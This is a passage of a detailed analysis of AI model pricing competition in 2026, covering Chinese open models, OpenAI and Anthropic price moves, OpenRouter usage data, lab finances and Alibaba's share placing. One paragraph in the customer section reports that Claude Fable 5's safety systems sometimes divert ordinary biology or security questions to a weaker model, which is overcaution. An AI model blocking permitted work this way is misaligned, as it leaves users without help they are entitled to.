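Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent AI scientist and investor, stated the conclusion most bluntly, telling Bloomberg that without Chinese open models, OpenAI and Anthropic would be "laughing all the way to the bank". Lee has an interest in this, because his company 01.ai offers open models to clients around the world, and VentureBeat reports that he also runs a large venture capital firm. But in an earlier talk to the TED AI conference, he predicted that the United States would keep its substantial lead in research and in business use of AI.

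### Whether Chinese models are close enough

The evidence supports the "death zone" claim for a lot of ordinary work but not for the hardest jobs. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reports that V4 Flash came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on complex coding tests and debuted above it in Arena's ranking for front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Opus 4.8 was a strong model, but Anthropic was already selling two better ones, Opus 5 and Fable 5.

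Bloomberg overstated the case for Qwen3.8-Max when it wrote that the model "appeared to match or exceed" Fable 5. Alibaba's own table shows Fable 5 ahead on most tests. AINews reports that Vals AI, an independent tester, ranked Qwen3.8-Max tenth of 43 models, level with Claude Opus 4.7. Two weeks later, a more careful Bloomberg analysis found that the top American systems were still more capable, according to Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026).

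Poe Zhao, a technology analyst in Beijing, made a stronger point. He told Bloomberg that DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025 had looked like an exception, while the recent launches suggest that China has "a repeatable system" for building models near the frontier. Zhao publishes a newsletter about Chinese technology, so he benefits from interest in the subject, but he isn't selling a model. The launches support his claim. Bloomberg counted five in eight weeks, including one video model, ByteDance's Seedance. The other four were language models from four different companies, so American labs can't expect the competition to end if one Chinese company falls behind.

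Whether the system keeps working may depend on how the Chinese companies caught up. Anthropic and some American politicians accuse them of illicit distillation, training a model on a better model's answers without permission. China's government calls the accusation "groundless" (Fortune, 2026). If the accusation is right, Chinese labs can follow the leaders cheaply but would find it much harder to overtake them, and American labs could slow them down by guarding their models better. If it is wrong, the Chinese labs' method doesn't prevent them from taking the lead.

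People also disagree about how much a small gap matters. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told the German broadcaster DW that for 98% of customers, a difference of 1% to 2% isn't worth paying 10 to 20 times more. He was talking about Kimi K3, but Fable 5 cost 3.7 times as much per task as Kimi K3, a much smaller difference than he suggests.

Small differences in accuracy can also add up when a model works as an agent. Suppose a job has 64 steps, the average for Qwen3.8-Max on GDPval-AA, and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time finishes about 27% of its jobs (0.98 to the power of 64). At 99%, it finishes about 53%, almost twice as many. Real agents can often correct their mistakes, so the true difference would usually be smaller. But for a one-step job such as summarising an email, the two models are practically the same, and Graylin is right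 that few people would pay much more for the better one.

### Whether customers are switching

Many customers are moving some of their work to cheaper models, but fewer seem to be leaving American labs completely. Dermot McGrath, who founded a consultancy for start-ups in Shanghai, told Bloomberg that when he researches hundreds of companies at a time, he has Anthropic's Claude Code draft the plan, then hands the work to DeepSeek's agents within the same software. He wouldn't have done this a few months earlier, because Chinese models were less reliable at using tools and at long jobs.

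McGrath's account is more useful than those of most of the people Bloomberg quoted, because he pays for both models and was describing what he does rather than predicting what others will do. His business is in China, which may make him more open to Chinese products than an American bank would be. But the research firm Gartner recommends that large companies do much the same, using V4 Flash for high-volume work and a more powerful model when Flash keeps failing or a case is unusual.

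Splitting work between models can save a lot of money. Cursor, which makes a coding application, estimated that building a web browser from scratch cost a little over $10,000 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 alone and $1,339 with the job split between Cursor's own model and Claude Opus 4.8, according to *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). Cursor has an interest in the result because it sells one of the cheaper models. Part of the $1,339 also went to Anthropic, so in this example OpenAI lost the work and another American lab gained some of it.

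In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), one AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, leaving 5% for OpenAI or Anthropic. A company that sends 100 tasks to Fable 5 at $3.15 each would spend $315. If it then moved 95 of them to V4 Flash at the August price of 3 cents each, Anthropic would still receive 85% of the company's spending, but that would be only $15.75. The company would need to send Anthropic 20 times as many hard tasks to bring that back to $315.

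In practice the fall would probably be smaller, because hard tasks cost more than easy ones and many companies already used cheaper models for some of their work. But the example shows that a lab can lose most of its revenue from its customers even if it still receives most of what they spend on AI.

### What the OpenRouter data show

The best public evidence of switching comes from the model marketplace OpenRouter. In July, Chinese models took the top five places for the first time, led by MiMo V2.5 from the phone maker Xiaomi. Minevich reports that Chinese models accounted for more than 60% of the platform's traffic, which exceeded 20 trillion tokens a week. American models' share had fallen from about 70% to about 30% in a year.

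By mid-July, Chinese models also handled 58% of the tokens that American companies used on the platform, even though those companies could have chosen American models just as easily.

Anthropic had only about 12% of the tokens but received roughly half of the money. Minevich takes these two figures from another analysis of OpenRouter's data, so they are approximate. They imply that the average Anthropic token brought in about seven times as much as the average token from everyone else (50 ÷ 12, divided by 50 ÷ 88). Since OpenAI, Google and others shared the remaining half with the Chinese companies, Chinese models had more than 60% of the use but less than half of the spending.

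American models may also have gained business even as their share fell from 70% to 30%. If total traffic on the platform grew to more than about 2.3 times its starting level over the year, they processed more tokens at the end than at the start.

OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers are mainly developers who want to switch between models easily, so they are the people most likely to change when a cheaper one appears. Large companies with OpenAI or Anthropic contracts usually buy from the lab or through a big cloud provider, and the figures don't include people with ChatGPT subscriptions. But they also exclude companies that run Chinese models on their own machines, so some use of open models isn't counted.

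Counting tokens also favours models that write a lot. A Hacker News user estimated that V4 Flash needs 3.6 times as many tokens as Gemini 3.6 Flash to do the same work. If each model did half the work, V4 Flash would account for 78% of the tokens (3.6 ÷ 4.6).

Low prices can also cause a sudden rise in use. Xiaomi cut prices on its MiMo models by as much as 99% in May, two months before MiMo V2.5 reached first place. Developers who arrive because of a discount may leave when it ends. DeepSeek's price rise in August tested this, but the July figures are too early to show the result.

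The data are good evidence that price-sensitive developers will use Chinese models when those models are much cheaper, but weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are losing their most valuable customers. The spending figures suggest that in July many customers were still willing to pay Anthropic a high price.

### Whether the labs have to cut prices

Both labs cut prices on some products that summer. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) says they were trying to keep cost-conscious customers who were switching to Chinese models. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, also credits Chinese competition for OpenAI's cuts and for Anthropic's decision to drop a planned price rise.

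Chinese competition was probably one cause, but the timing suggests that V4 Flash wasn't the main one. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 31 July, the same day DeepSeek released the new version of V4 Flash, so it could hardly have been reacting to the chart that people shared widely a few days later. American companies were also competing with one another. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 both scored within a point of V4 Flash, and a later Meta model, Muse Spark 1.2, cost much less per task than OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships. Lee's remark is therefore exaggerated. Without Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic could have raised prices more freely, but competition from Google and Meta would still have limited them.

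The biggest price cut came at the cheap end of the market, in the death zone. Fable 5 stayed at $50 per million output tokens, almost 180 times V4 Flash's price in July. Anthropic could not have kept selling Fable 5 at that price if buyers had seen the two models as equivalent. Chinese models seem so far to have weakened the labs' pricing power much more for routine work than for difficult work.

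How long the pressure lasts depends on whether Chinese companies can afford to keep their prices this low. Rob Lea, a senior analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, said they had become "trapped in a brutal price war" and were putting market share ahead of profit. He also said ByteDance was offering a 99% discount to market rates. Lea works for the research arm of the company that published the story, but he assesses companies for investors and has no obvious reason to favour either side.

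If Lea is right, investors and other businesses, such as Alibaba's shopping sites, are subsidizing some of the low prices, which will rise when the funders run out of money or patience. DeepSeek's price increase fits this, although a shortage of computing power could also explain it, since the company charges most when Chinese demand is highest. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026), however, reports that analysts in June expected prices in China to keep falling because models were becoming more alike and cheaper to run. Savings in computing can put lasting pressure on everyone's prices. Both explanations are probably partly true, but the companies don't publish the costs that would show how much each contributes.

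### Whether the valuations need high margins

*AI could end up too cheap to control* (2026) warns that competition could make frontier AI a low-margin business. According to the article, investors valued OpenAI and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion each in July 2026. Bloomberg reported that both hoped to be worth at least that much when they went public.

The concern is that lower profit margins raise the revenue a company needs to justify its valuation. If investors pay 25 times annual profit, a company needs $40 billion of profit a year to be worth $1 trillion. That requires $100 billion in revenue at a 40% profit margin and $400 billion at a 10% margin.

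Price cuts reduce profit by a larger percentage than they reduce revenue. Suppose a lab charges $100 for work that costs it $40, making a $60 profit. If it cuts the price to $80, its profit falls to $40, and it has to sell 50% more to earn the same total. At $50, it makes $10 and has to sell six times as much. The lab needs a smaller increase in sales if its own costs are also falling, as they have been across the industry.

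A lab can therefore charge less and still justify a high valuation if lower prices bring in enough new work. Agents make that possible because companies can use them for jobs that weren't worth the cost at higher prices. But rivals can compete for the same work, so a lab also has to give customers a reason to choose it. According to The Next Web, the American labs' answer is that the most valuable business is moving from models to agents, tools and help deploying them, where customers will pay more for a supplier they trust.

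This last step is the hardest for outsiders to test, because a valuation reflects profits that investors expect many years from now. It also applies to Chinese companies, as shown by the fall in Z.ai's shares after Kimi K3 launched. No American lab had suffered a similar fall by the time Bloomberg described the death zone.

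## How OpenAI and Anthropic have responded on price

OpenAI and Anthropic made their two best-known price moves of the summer before Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August, so neither can be a response to the launch. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5 on 24 July (The Next Web, *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price*). OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on 30 July (31 July in China). But both moves came after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and Alibaba released its preview on 20 July.

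The table shows the main changes in list price per million tokens. The original GPT-5.6 prices come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, and OpenAI's November prices come from its *Flagship models*.

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5, same as Opus 4.8 | $25, same as Opus 4.8 |
| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 → $0.20 | $6.00 → $1.20 |
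| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 → $2.00 | $15 → $12 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 → $4 | $30 → $20 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10, same as Fable 5 | $50, same as Fable 5 |
| Early September | GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2 | $10 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 |

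### Moves before the launch

Anthropic charged the same for Opus 5 as for Opus 4.8, so customers got a better model for the same money. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score on CursorBench, a coding test, at half the cost per task.

The Decoder interprets Opus 5 as a response to pressure from GPT-5.6 Sol and Chinese competitors. But Anthropic can't have developed the model in the eight days after Kimi K3 came out, and although it could have changed the price in that time, it didn't. Anthropic had also made its best models cheaper before July. Fable 5, released in June, cost less than half as much as Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier top model, according to Anthropic.

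The Luna cut looks more like a reaction to competitors. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points out that price cuts often come months after a launch, but OpenAI made this one after only three weeks. OpenAI credited efficiency gains. Its *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says Sol, under human direction, rewrote some of the software that runs the models, which helped cut the cost of serving the model by 20%. Sol's experiments also made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate, they reduce the cost per token by about 30% (0.80 ÷ 1.15 = 0.70). The rest of the 80% price cut must have come from other savings or a lower profit margin.

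OpenAI's price cut for Luna was probably not aimed mainly at Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. Luna cost about 7 cents per task after the cut. OpenAI had reduced its input, cached and output rates by 80% each, so a task must have cost about 35 cents before. That was already well below Kimi K3's 86 cents and Qwen3.8-Max's $1.13, though both of those models scored higher. Luna's closer rivals were DeepSeek V4 Flash and Google's low-priced models. VentureBeat's *AI price wars* reports that the cut came a few days after Google introduced two cheap models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

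OpenAI may have been considering price cuts even before Kimi K3. *The Great AI Token War* (DoremonAI, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal story of 10 June that OpenAI was weighing them. The post is weak evidence because its author is a pseudonymous blogger, and because it is dated June but refers to prices for GPT-5.6, which OpenAI didn't launch until July.

Chinese competition had already been building for months. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) argues that dozens of Chinese companies now produce competitive models. For example, the food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June, and by the end of the month it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter. With so many launches, almost any American price cut will have come shortly after a Chinese one, so timing alone is weak evidence that a particular launch caused a cut.

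### Moves after the launch

On 21 August, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, the first cut that could be a response to Qwen3.8-Max. It was a promotion lasting until at least 21 November, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Cuts Developer Pricing For Frontier GPT-5.6 Sol Model* (2026) links the cut to growing competition from Anthropic and Chinese models.

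Competition from Anthropic explains OpenAI's price cut for Sol better than the Qwen3.8-Max launch does. On the example job of 100,000 input and 20,000 output tokens, Sol had cost $1.10, 10% more than Opus 5. The cut lowered that to $0.80, 20% less than Opus 5 but still two and a half times the price of Qwen3.8-Max. OpenAI was also about to replace Sol as its best model, and companies often discount products they are about to replace.

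On 1 September Anthropic kept the headline price of Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50 but cut the price of cached input by 75%, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). If the charge for storing new text stayed the same, this cut the input bill for the example 64-step agent job from about $14.08 to $6.52.

The new cached rate of $0.25 is the only American price in the period that matches Alibaba's price for Qwen3.8-Max. The match could easily be a coincidence, since a round 75% cut from $1.00 also comes to $0.25.

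OpenAI then raised the price of its best model. GPT-6 Astra launched in early September at $10 and $50, the same as Fable 5.1 and two and a half times what OpenAI was charging for Sol. The price had already been rising. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* lists input at $2.50 for GPT-5.4 and $5 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI argued that Astra needs fewer tokens and fewer retries, so the cost per task rises by less than the list price. Even so, OpenAI is unlikely to have raised its top price a month after Qwen3.8-Max launched if that model had put serious pressure on it.

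On 22 September, OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. OpenAI priced GPT-6 Sol at half the promotional price of GPT-5.6 Sol. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 performed as well as Fable 5.1 and cost around 40% less to run than Opus 5. Neither company could have prepared a model and its price in a few hours, so the timing shows rivalry more than a direct reaction to the other's release.

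The clearest case of one lab following another on price came in November. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 on 9 November at $8 and $40, 20% below GPT-6 Astra. Its cached input cost $0.20, 80% less than Astra's (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same $8 and $40 eight days later (date from EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026).

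OpenAI's cut does not appear to be a response to Qwen4-Max, although Alibaba had launched that model only the day before. GPT-6.2 Astra's input and output prices match Fable 5.2's exactly, but its input costs more than five times as much as Qwen4-Max's and its output almost nine times as much. OpenAI also lowered Astra's cached rate from $1.00 to $0.40, which was still twice Anthropic's. Together with the lower charge for storing text, this cuts the input bill for the 64-step job from $14.08 to $7.23.

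### Cheap models and top models

Prices fell much further for cheap models than for the best ones. The table shows what the same 100,000-token job cost in July, before OpenAI's cuts, and in late November.

| Type of model | July 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cheapest | $0.22 (GPT-5.6 Luna) | $0.02 (GPT-6 Luna) | −91% |
| OpenAI's mid-range | $0.55 (GPT-5.6 Terra) | $0.20 (GPT-6.1 Terra) | −64% |
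| OpenAI's best | $1.10 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | $1.60 (GPT-6.2 Astra) | +45% |
| Anthropic's best | $2.00 (Claude Fable 5) | $1.60 (Claude Fable 5.2) | −20% |

The GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra prices come from OpenAI's published rate card for business customers. At those prices, Terra is cheaper per token than Alibaba's best models, since the job costs $0.24 on Qwen4-Max and $0.32 on Qwen3.8-Max. Terra may still cost more per task if it uses more tokens.

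OpenAI's model names make it harder to see that the job now costs more on the company's best model than it did in July. Sol was the best model then, but since September it has been the everyday model below Astra. The job costs $0.40 on GPT-6.2 Sol, 64% less than it cost on GPT-5.6 Sol in July.

Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the business-spending company Ramp, told Fortune that a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic was making it harder for them to profit from AI. He said that optimistic investors expect better models to cost more, "but that is not how normal technology makes it to market". His view fits the prices of models at any fixed level of ability. Three weeks after releasing Fable 5.1, Anthropic was selling Opus 5.5, which performed similarly, for much less. His view fits the price of the best available model less well, because OpenAI was able to charge more for Astra than for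 anything it sold in July, though competition from Fable 5.2 forced OpenAI to cut that price within about ten weeks.

### Revenue and losses

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing".

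Some September reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026) explains that the higher number counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The $20 billion difference therefore doesn't reflect a fall in revenue, and the two companies' revenues aren't directly comparable.

The two months of flat revenue began at about the time OpenAI halved the price of its everyday model. A customer who moved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol and used the same number of tokens would have paid half as much, so revenue could stay flat even if use was growing quickly. OpenAI may also have lost business to Anthropic or Google, or its customers may have limited their spending. Growth in ChatGPT subscriptions could have slowed too, which the token price cuts wouldn't explain because OpenAI left subscription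 prices unchanged in July and August.

Price cuts can't be the main reason for OpenAI's losses. In the third quarter, its revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). Its costs, which include computing and research, were more than double its revenue, so it would still have lost $0.9 billion if it had charged twice as much and kept every customer.

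Anthropic is probably more exposed to token prices. It filed to go public in October and added its third-quarter results on 2 November. Revenue was $16.95 billion, most of it from customers paying for tokens and a smaller part from subscription deals, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

Anthropic's growth slowed, too. 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* that revenue rose 47% from the second quarter to the third, after rising 144% the quarter before. Percentage growth tends to fall as a company gets larger, but the increase in dollars also shrank, from about $6.8 billion to about $5.4 billion. Lower prices may have contributed, although Anthropic cut few prices before late September. Other possible reasons are competition from OpenAI and customers choosing Opus 5 instead of the more expensive Fable 5.

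Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss to an extra $5 billion of short-term computing and about $2 billion of non-cash costs for a programme that matches charitable donations. It did not cite price cuts. Without the donation costs, it would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, compared with 8.4% in the second quarter. If the second quarter had no similar charge, the price war had not yet reduced Anthropic's underlying margin.

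Anthropic's computing costs grew faster than its revenue, rising from about 55% of revenue in the first half of the year to 58% in the third quarter. Anthropic may have earned less on each token, but the increase could also be because it spent more on training or paid more for scarce chips.

Anthropic's net loss is much less useful for judging prices because $94 billion of the $104 billion loss for the first nine months was an accounting charge related to financing agreements (AP, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, 2026).

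The quarter ended eight days after Opus 5.5 came out and well before the Fable 5.2 price cut. Fourth-quarter results will be the first to show the full effect of Anthropic's lower prices.

Investors had become more cautious about both companies by November. 吕 reports that some were considering valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, down from an expected $2 trillion or so, and that OpenAI had lowered its target from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion. 吕 attributes this to falling technology shares, more expensive financing for data centres and doubts about how soon the spending would pay off. Both figures were still higher than the nearly $1 trillion at which investors valued each company in July, when the Chinese launches caused the most alarm.

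### Cheap American models

Companies outside China also sell cheap models. After OpenAI cut Luna's price, Constellation Research's *OpenAI cuts price of GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Terra* predicted that open models from both the United States and China would put pressure on the leading labs' prices.

Meta's Muse Ember, which came out by 9 November, is a closer rival to Alibaba's models than to Anthropic's. Artificial Analysis reports in *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36...* (November 2026) that Ember scored 36 on the current Intelligence Index. The September revision of Qwen3.8-Max scored 34. Muse Wonder, a larger Meta model that cost about 50 times as much per task as Ember, scored 44, one point more than Qwen4-Max. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65.

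Like Alibaba, Meta can subsidize cheap models with profits from another business, in its case advertising. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such business, so Meta could keep pressure on their prices even if every Chinese company raised its own.

Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December, competes more directly with Chinese models, and Amazon presents it as an American alternative to them. Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85% at ten times the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (December 2026). If Ergo costs $1 per attempt and Opus 5.5 costs $10, each success costs about $1.54 with Ergo and $11.76 with Opus 5.5, assuming that software can recognise a failed attempt at no cost. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did better than Ergo on two other coding tests.

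Ergo came out too late to explain any of the price cuts in the first table, and Ember can hardly explain the Fable 5.2 cut. Ergo and Ember matter more for what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge from now on.

### What business customers want

In a McKinsey study published in July, 46% of companies said they had gone over their AI budgets by as much as 30%, while only 5% said they had come in under budget. The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI’s Affordability* reports the study along with a Citi estimate that Chinese companies charged as little as $0.18 per million tokens, against an American average of $4. This comparison exaggerates the possible saving because it sets the lowest Chinese price against the average American one.

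A company can also save money by moving from one American supplier to another. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, had gained ground on Anthropic's Claude Code because it was cheaper. A programmer who switches to Codex puts as much pressure on Anthropic's prices as one who switches to Qwen.

Some customers wanted to rely less on Claude for reasons other than price. Fable 5's safety systems sometimes pass a question on biology or computer security to a less capable model. Joseph Perla, whose company routes work between models, told Axios that this was partly why his users were looking elsewhere. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often. A price cut would not have fixed this problem, so price does not explain every customer's departure.

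Political risk is a reason to avoid Chinese models. In July President Trump threatened to block American access to them, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions over alleged theft of intellectual property, according to DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026). A company that had built a product on Qwen might have to replace the model at short notice. Open weights protect it only partly, because Alibaba can't take back weights that a customer has downloaded, but an American ban could make them illegal to use. Ergo avoids this risk, which may matter more to some buyers than Kimi K3.1 Pro's better coding scores.

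Buyers may also doubt that test scores reflect how well a model works in practice. Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, compared models trained on a better model's answers to students taught to pass tests without fully understanding the subject. But she also credited much of Kimi K3's success to talent and resources. A company can check how well a model performs by trying it on its own work, which costs little if the model is cheap.

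Data protection also gives American labs a way to compete for banks and hospitals without matching Chinese prices. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced safeguards that it says protect business customers just as well as a promise to keep none of their data would, while still letting it detect misuse.

### Whether more use makes up for lower prices

OpenAI argues that lower prices create new demand. It expects companies to use Luna for work that had been too expensive to automate on a large scale, such as reading large collections of documents and sorting customer messages. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said Luna had made possible uses that Replit hadn't expected to build for a long time. OpenAI published his comment in its announcement, so he can't be taken as a typical customer, but OpenAI's argument is plausible, especially for agents.

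After an 80% price cut, customers must use five times as many tokens for revenue to stay the same. The example job costs one-eleventh as much on GPT-6 Luna as it did at GPT-5.6 Luna's original price, so customers would need to use 11 times as many tokens to make up for that drop.

Anthropic's 47% growth in a single quarter shows how fast demand for AI was rising, but not that lower prices caused it, because Anthropic's headline prices barely changed during most of that quarter. OpenAI is a better test, since it cut prices sooner and by more. Its revenue was flat from late September to late November, which suggests that extra use had so far roughly made up for the lower prices. But two months is a short time for companies to build the new products that cheap tokens make possible.

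Anthropic can't afford to wait long for that demand. It has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, although about $214 billion of this is conditional or can be cancelled. About $69.8 billion is due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than the company would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate.

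## Alibaba's shares and results after the launch

Alibaba's shares kept most of their launch-day gain for almost three weeks. On Friday 21 August they closed in Hong Kong at HK$123.0, 1.8% below their HK$125.2 price on 3 August. The next trading day they fell 8.5%, after Alibaba sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. By 19 November Alibaba's shares had lost more than a third of their launch-day value.

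### The June-quarter results

Alibaba reported its June-quarter results on 20 August. The quarter ended about five weeks before the launch, so the results included no revenue from Qwen3.8-Max. But they were the first test of whether the cloud business was growing as fast as Eddie Wu had promised.

Cloud revenue rose 45% from a year earlier to 48.4 billion yuan, which Alibaba (2026) calls its fastest growth in 22 quarters. AI products brought in 12.4 billion yuan, up from 9.0 billion in the March quarter. According to Statementdog's transcript of the earnings call, *阿里巴巴 (BABA) 2027 Q1 法說會逐字稿*, Wu said that annualised recurring revenue from models and applications had passed 16 billion yuan in August. That was twice the figure management gave in May. To reach Wu's year-end target of 30 billion, it would have to grow about 17% a month from the end of August, slower than the pace since May.

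Profit was much weaker. Adjusted EBITA fell by 11.5 billion yuan, or 30%, to 27.3 billion. Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) shows that most of the drop came from a new segment, AI Labs and Applications, which contains the model developers, the Qwen app and QwenWork. The segment's loss widened by 10.6 billion yuan to 13.9 billion. Net income fell 75%, partly because of smaller investment gains and a write-down of past acquisitions.

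Developing models and running the Qwen app reduced Alibaba's profit for the quarter more than capital expenditure did. Reuters' *Alibaba profit falls 75% after ramping up AI infrastructure spending* (2026) reports that adjusted profit missed forecasts because of heavy capital expenditure, but that spending reduces profit only indirectly. A company pays for a server at once but spreads the cost over the server's working life when it calculates profit. If the equipment lasts five years, the 67.7 billion yuan that Alibaba spent in the quarter will reduce profit by about 3.4 billion yuan a quarter.

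The capital expenditure had a much larger effect on cash. It was 75% higher than a year earlier and two and a half times the March quarter's, and it left free cash flow at minus 44.7 billion yuan. Alibaba attributed the increase to the timing of purchases, extra general-purpose processors for AI agents, and higher prices for chip components. Because of those higher prices, some of the additional spending did not add capacity.

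Alibaba's ADS fell as much as 5.4% in New York on 20 August but closed 1.3% higher at $130.53, according to KrASIA. In Hong Kong the next day, the shares opened 2.4% higher and closed about 2.5% lower. The ADS then fell 8.6% to $119.34 in New York on Friday.

### The HK$80 billion placing

On Sunday 23 August, Alibaba signed an agreement for a placing, which is a sale of new shares to selected investors, usually below the market price. It announced the placing before the Hong Kong market opened on Monday. Alibaba sold 710 million shares at HK$112.70 each to investors outside the United States and promised to spend all the proceeds on its full-stack AI business.

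RTHK's *Alibaba launches HK$80 billion share placement* (2026) describes the placement as the largest sale of new shares ever by a company already listed in Hong Kong. Two people familiar with the deal said that demand was strong and that sovereign wealth funds were among the buyers. People close to a share sale have a reason to say demand is strong, but Alibaba did sell a very large amount of stock in one weekend.

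After fees, Alibaba received HK$79.7 billion, or about 69 billion yuan. That is just enough to cover the June quarter's capital expenditure.

Alibaba needed the money even though it held 475 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments at the end of June, because debt offsets much of that sum. Toby Xu, the chief financial officer, put net cash at about $30.7 billion, down from about $38 billion in March. Free cash flow was minus $6.6 billion in the June quarter, and at that rate the net cash would run out in less than five quarters.

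Raising money by selling shares had also become more expensive. In September 2025, Alibaba borrowed $3.2 billion through notes convertible into shares at $193.15 per ADS. The placing price was equivalent to about $115 per ADS, 40% below that conversion price.

The new shares dilute existing holders, which means that each old share now represents a smaller part of the company. Alibaba had 19,175 million shares before the sale:

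new holders' stake = 710 ÷ (19,175 + 710) = 3.57%

The filing also gives 3.70%, which is the number of new shares divided by the number of shares before the placing. An investor who owned 1% of Alibaba before the placing owned 0.964% afterwards.

If profit stayed the same, earnings per share would fall by 3.57%, but Alibaba can make up the difference with what it earns on the new cash. At the end of July the shares traded at 17.7 times annual earnings, so that cash has to earn roughly 6% a year after tax to keep earnings per share unchanged. Alibaba's management expects AI equipment to earn far more than that.

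### Why the discount was both 3.6% and 8.4%

The two figures compare the same placing price with Friday's closing prices in two different markets.

| Reference price | Per ordinary share | Discount at HK$112.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong close, 21 August | HK$123.00 | 8.4% |
| New York close, 21 August ($119.34 per ADS) | HK$116.95 | 3.6% |
| New York average, five days to 21 August | HK$123.80 | 9.0% |

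Alibaba used the New York close, converted at 7.8399 Hong Kong dollars to the US dollar and divided by eight. Caixin's *Alibaba's $12 Billion Share Sale to Fund AI Push Sends Stock Lower* (2026) uses the Hong Kong close. RTHK's report, which carries Reuters' text, mixes up the two markets by giving HK$123.00 as Friday's close and then describing HK$112.70 as 3.6% below it.

The 3.6% discount to the New York close better measures how much Alibaba had to lower the price to attract buyers, because New York closed about 12 hours after Hong Kong and had the more recent price. Professional investors would not have paid HK$123 on Sunday for shares that had last traded in New York at the equivalent of HK$117. The 8.4% discount to the Hong Kong close matters more to a Hong Kong shareholder whose shares were worth HK$123 each going into the weekend.

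The same time difference explains more than half of Monday's 8.5% fall. A 4.9% drop would have brought the Hong Kong shares level with Friday's New York close. They ended the day at about HK$112.5, slightly below the placing price and 3.8% below the New York price.

That further 3.8% is far more than the discount alone can explain. If the old shares were worth HK$116.95 each and the new ones came in at HK$112.70, the average afterwards would be:

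(19,175 × 116.95 + 710 × 112.70) ÷ 19,885 = HK$116.80

The discount therefore cost existing shareholders only about 0.1%. The rest of the fall, 3.7%, took roughly HK$80 billion off Alibaba's value, about as much as the placing raised. Some of that may reflect the market's move that day, and some is probably mechanical, since few buyers will pay much more than HK$112.70 just after a huge block of shares has been sold at that price. But investors also learned that Alibaba expected to need more cash than its shopping business could supply, and Caixin attributes the fall to investors' worries about the cost of AI.

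Alibaba's shares closed on Monday at about HK$112.5, below their pre-launch close of HK$117.0 and back where they had been before the July preview.

### Whether the launch helped the sale

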